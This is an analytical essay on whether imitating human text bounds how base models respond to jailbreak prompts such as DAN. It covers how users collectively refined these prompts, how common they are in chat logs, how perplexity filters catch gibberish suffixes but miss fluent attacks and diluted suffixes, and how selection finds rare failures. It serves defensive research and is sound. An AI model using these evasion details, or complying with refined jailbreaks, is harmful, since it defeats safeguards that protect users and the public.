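Role-play may also distort the measurements. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) reports that the same trait corresponds to different directions under different personas, so a direction found in the default assistant may be less reliable when the model plays another character. A weak harm signal under a DAN prompt could therefore mean either that the model did not recognise the harm or that it represented the harm in a way the researchers were not measuring.

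## Whether prompts refined against a model are ordinary human text

Limiting the imitation bound to text that people write excludes machine-found suffixes but seems to include DAN. Many of the people who wrote versions of DAN tested them on ChatGPT, read the replies and changed the wording, much as a program searches for a suffix. If the search matters more than who carries it out, "text a human wrote" is the wrong condition for the bound.

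### How people wrote the prompts

Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that had shared at least one jailbreak prompt, and 632 of them shared only one. But 28 accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine each. The most active, a Discord user, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

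Jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of the ordinary prompts that people shared. They grew longer during 2023, peaking in June, September and November, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. Prompts in the original DAN family averaged 426 tokens, while those in a later, more elaborate family averaged 934. We would expect this pattern if users were adding sentences to get past each new defence. Even so, most jailbreak prompts stayed close in meaning to innocent role-play requests.

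Users also selected prompts collectively. Commenters often discussed whether a shared prompt worked, and one website let visitors vote on prompts. Over 90% of the prompt families that Shen and colleagues identified had fewer than nine prompts, and these small families lasted 42 days on average. The larger ones lasted 208 days on average and involved 24 accounts each. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copied and varied the prompts that worked, while those that failed to spread soon disappeared.

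Someone who posted a single prompt may have been passing on the result of many other people's attempts. The data don't include the drafts that users discarded, so the total number of attempts is unknown.

### How common the prompts are in real conversations

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free, anonymous access to OpenAI's chat models and collected about 1.04 million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. They searched for seven well-known jailbreak prompts and found DAN 2,337 times, from 531 users. That is about one in 450 conversations if each occurrence was a separate conversation, or one in 1,100 exchanges if they counted by exchange. The seven prompts appeared 9,845 times in total, and about two-thirds of those were three prompts whose names suggest that users wanted erotica.

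DAN succeeded only 16% of the time by their measure, but success meant that an automatic classifier flagged the reply as toxic, so calmly worded instructions for a crime might not count. Shen and colleagues found almost no toxic replies to prompts from the original DAN family, so the 16% probably understates how often DAN got an answer.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected a million conversations with 25 models in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of them. The researchers counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the tool flagged anything the user wrote. By that definition, 368 of 7,304 conversations with GPT-4 were attempts, and the model produced flagged text in 109 conversations. This count includes plain insults and sexual requests and could miss a politely worded role-play prompt, so it is weak evidence of how common prompts like DAN were.

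*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched both collections for jailbreak tactics and found that role play and fictional characters were among the most common themes. These themes may still be rare among conversations overall. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) notes that anonymous public platforms attract more jailbreak attempts than commercial services do, so DAN's share of all chatbot use was probably lower than its share of WildChat. DAN did not appear in the text that trained the first version of ChatGPT, because nobody had written it yet.

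### Filters that block improbable text

A defender could define humanlike text by how probable it is instead of by who wrote it. Perplexity filters already work this way. They run a prompt through a language model and calculate how badly the model predicts it:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token given the tokens before it) ]

Here n is the number of tokens in the prompt. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 30, the perplexity is 30. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

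In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to measure the perplexity of prompts. Nearly 90% of their machine-found attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, while human-written jailbreaks scored much like ordinary text. A classifier they then trained on perplexity and length caught 355 of the 359 machine-found attacks in their test set and none of the 23 human-written ones.

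A forum post, *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, reproduced the measurements. Most human-written jailbreaks had a perplexity between 20 and 60, within the range of 10 to 90 that covered most of a set of ordinary prompts.

A program that searches for a suffix can try any token in any position, and the usual search does not reward good grammar, so most of the tokens it picks are surprising. Someone refining DAN also looks for words that affect the model, but chooses among sentences a person would naturally write.

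*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) describes a perplexity filter that caught at least 99% of the attack suffixes used against each of five models. The researchers then made the search program favour predictable text as well. At the strongest setting where the attack was still of some use, only 20% of the results passed a stricter filter that checked ten tokens at a time. That filter also blocked about one in ten ordinary prompts.

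Later work suggests that readability matters more than whether a person or a program wrote the text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) studied instructions that attackers hide in material such as emails. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against a search method that produces gibberish but poorly against one that produces readable text.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a filter on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources. The filter flagged none of them in 3,000 checks across six models and five thresholds. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any filter.

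The largest study, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), covers 2.2 million conversations. It compared jailbreaks with normal conversations on a dozen measures, including how predictable the text was, and only three of 36 comparisons showed more than a negligible difference. However, it counted any exchange in which both the user and the model were toxic as a successful jailbreak, even if the user had tried no technique. It also found that the complexity of what users wrote stayed stable over time, whereas the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected grew longer. The two results are compatible because most toxic messages are not carefully built prompts.

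A condition based on perplexity therefore excludes suffixes but leaves DAN inside the bound. It can also miss a suffix attached to a long request, because perplexity is an average over the whole prompt. The forum post models a typical attack as a 28-token suffix with a perplexity of 25,000, attached to a request with a perplexity of 10. The whole prompt has a perplexity of about 1,800 if the request is 14 tokens long, but only about 15 if it is 500 tokens long. A filter that checks only the whole prompt's perplexity would let the longer one through.

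### What a good average allows

Training has a similar limitation, because it makes a base model a good imitator on average across its training text. We can measure the remaining gap with the KL divergence from people to the model. The average is a weighted sum over types of text:

average divergence = Σ (share of texts of that type) × (divergence on that type)

Suppose the average divergence is 0.01 nats per text. Over a 500-token text, that is 0.00002 nats per token, so the model would be a very good imitator. A type of prompt that makes up one text in a million could still have a divergence of up to 0.01 / 0.000001, or 10,000 nats, without pushing the average above 0.01.

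A much smaller divergence than that is enough for a model to behave in a way no person would. If people never comply with a certain type of prompt and the model complies with probability q, the divergence on that type can be as low as −ln(1 − q). For a model that complies 99.9% of the time, this is only 6.9 nats.

The figure is low because the divergence weights each reply by how often people give it. The divergence rises when a model makes human replies rarer, but rises no further if the replies it gives instead are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues point out that imitation can be relied on to keep the divergence small only in this direction.

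The table shows the highest compliance rate that an average of 0.01 nats permits when no person would comply.

| Share of texts that are of this type | Largest possible divergence on them | Highest possible compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 nats | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 nats | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 nat | 63% |
| 1 in 450 | 4.5 nats | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 nats | Practically 100% |

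The fourth row uses the highest estimate of DAN's frequency in WildChat. Even at that frequency, a model with an excellent average could comply with DAN prompts nearly every time. If a type of prompt never appears in the text we average over, the average doesn't limit how the model responds to it.

Dividing by the number of tokens can make the gap look smaller than it is. In the Mixtral experiment, Cohen and colleagues allowed the trained teacher the same total divergence over a longer conversation, which lowered the divergence per token. The teacher stayed silent for at least as large a share of the time, because it needed the divergence mainly to switch into silence and could then stay silent with little further divergence. They advise developers to watch total divergence.

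A worst-case guarantee would apply to every prompt, however rare. The imitator that asks for help has such a guarantee as long as the true demonstrator remains on its shortlist, but chat models have only the average-case guarantee.

### How selection finds the exceptions

A failure that affects one text in a million would seldom matter if users sent prompts at random. People who write jailbreaks are looking for the failures. If each new prompt has a 0.1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 3,000 works is

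1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 95%.

Four versions tried from each of the 803 accounts would add up to that many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues give the same formula but warn that real attempts are not independent. A user who learns from each failure would probably need fewer attempts.

The number of attempts can also affect which method looks best. Nguyen and colleagues compared their science-fiction template with a method that keeps rewording the request. On Vicuna, the rewording method was ahead by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 replies and the template got one. The rewording method was behind by 50 points when both could collect five. The researchers also had it run fewer separate searches in the second comparison, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole change.

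Selecting a prompt that works reliably is more powerful than repeating a weak one. Someone who repeats a weak prompt may eventually get one bad answer by luck, but the next user who tries it will probably get a refusal. DAN 9.0 worked in all 200 trials, so its writers had found reliable wording that anyone could then paste in.

A swindler can also try 3,000 people once each. If each has a 0.1% chance of believing the story, the swindler is just as likely to find a victim. But a story that fools one unusually trusting person will often fail on the next, whereas every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. The swindler also can't keep refining the story on one person, because that person would remember the earlier attempts.

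The closest human equivalent to a model facing refined prompts would be someone who forgot every conversation once it ended and faced thousands of attempts by people sharing what had worked. Many careful people might eventually give way under those conditions. The success of a heavily refined prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has worse standards than a person, but it is good evidence that the model is unsafe to offer to the public, because users can attack it in this way.

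Selection would also bias an experiment that gave the same role-play texts to people and base models. If users had refined the texts against models, the models would probably do worse than people even if they were no easier to persuade in general. Researchers could make the comparison fair by using texts that nobody had refined, or by refining some against people as well.

### Situations without precedent

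Selection works only if the model has failures to find. Cohen and colleagues explain why even an ideal imitator with a lot of data would have some.

Suppose that under one hypothesis a person always acts carefully, and under a second she acts in exactly the same way until some new kind of event happens, then follows a different rule. The two hypotheses make identical predictions before the event, so no amount of earlier data can change their relative weight. Cohen and colleagues assume an imitator that favors simpler hypotheses, halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. If the second hypothesis takes 20 more bits, it keeps about a millionth of the weight of the first, so the imitator cannot rule out the different rule when the event happens.

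More data makes particular events less surprising, but new surprises keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows extremely slowly over time.

In December 2022, a base model had plenty of evidence about the lines an author would write for DAN, because stories about rebellious machines were common. It had no examples of how a conscientious person doing ChatGPT's job would answer the same prompt, because nobody had held that job. The prompt was therefore new only if the imitation bound refers to the person doing that job rather than to the author writing DAN's lines.

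DAN's rule, to do whatever the user asks, is also very simple. Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator should be especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour in a new situation. They do not discuss DAN, and their proof concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis. Neural networks resemble this ideal only loosely.

A weight of one in a million would not make a model comply often, so something has to amplify it, and in their account that is reinforcement learning. Users who test prompts may do something similar from outside the model by finding the wording that makes the unlikely rule seem most likely. Much of DAN's success would then come from the model's uncertainty and a search, and it would make little difference whether people or a program ran the search.

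### DAN transcripts in later training text

Since 2023, copies of DAN, articles about it and many of the replies have appeared on the web. A model trained on this text should be less uncertain than earlier models about what follows a DAN prompt. The more the replies show ChatGPT playing along rather than refusing, the more likely the model should be to comply.

WildChat shows that developers can end up training on such material directly. Zhao and colleagues further trained a Llama 2 model on the raw conversations they had collected up to mid-July 2023, which probably included many DAN prompts and both kinds of reply. The resulting model scored 6.35 out of 10 on a general test of chat ability, compared with 6.26 for Llama 2's own chat version, and did particularly well at role-play. The test did not measure whether the model had become easier to jailbreak.

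Nobody seems to have trained the same model with and without DAN transcripts and compared the results. A good experiment would also vary the share of transcripts that end in refusal. If the model's response to DAN depended mostly on that share, it would be evidence more about which transcripts were collected than about how people behave.

Training on old transcripts would help less with new prompts. Once users learn that DAN fails, they can look for wording the transcripts do not cover, and the model is again in a situation with little precedent.

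### Text that nobody selected against the model

The bound could work if it were limited to text that people wrote without selecting it for its effect on the model. This would exclude machine-found suffixes and the later versions of DAN, since both were selected for that effect. It would also exclude fluent attacks written by programs, which a perplexity filter would let through.

Applying the condition requires knowing something about a text's history. People cannot have refined a passage against a model that did not exist when they wrote it. But Shen and colleagues found that prompts written for ChatGPT also worked on other companies' models, so text refined against a similar model should count as selected too.

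By this standard, the first DAN prompt is a borderline case, since Walker tested it for about an hour and a half before posting it. The grandma story is hard to classify. Its author may have typed it without revising it, but people shared the conversation because it had worked, so the well-known version was in a sense selected for working.

Researchers could test the bound under this condition with the 13,735 ordinary prompts that Shen and colleagues collected. Some of these ask ChatGPT to play a character for innocent reasons, so their writers had no refusal to overcome. Researchers would attach harmful requests to a random sample of these role-play prompts and compare a good base model's replies with people's. If the model complied much more often than people did, the bound would fail on text that nobody had selected. If the gap appeared only with refined prompts, a defender of the bound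 could reasonably attribute it to the search.

Failures would not be negligible even if the text were unselected. With an average divergence of 0.01 nats, the bound in the first row of the table allows the model to do something no person would do in 1% of cases, or 10,000 times in a million conversations. That figure also assumes that the conversations resemble the text used to compute the average, but conversations with a chatbot are quite unlike most of the web.

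For a public chatbot, the condition also fails quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the first DAN guide appeared 15 days later. A developer could preserve the condition for longer by giving access only to people who do not want to break the system. The developer would also have to avoid later training that rewards results, because reinforcement learning can find the model's unlikely behaviours without help from users.
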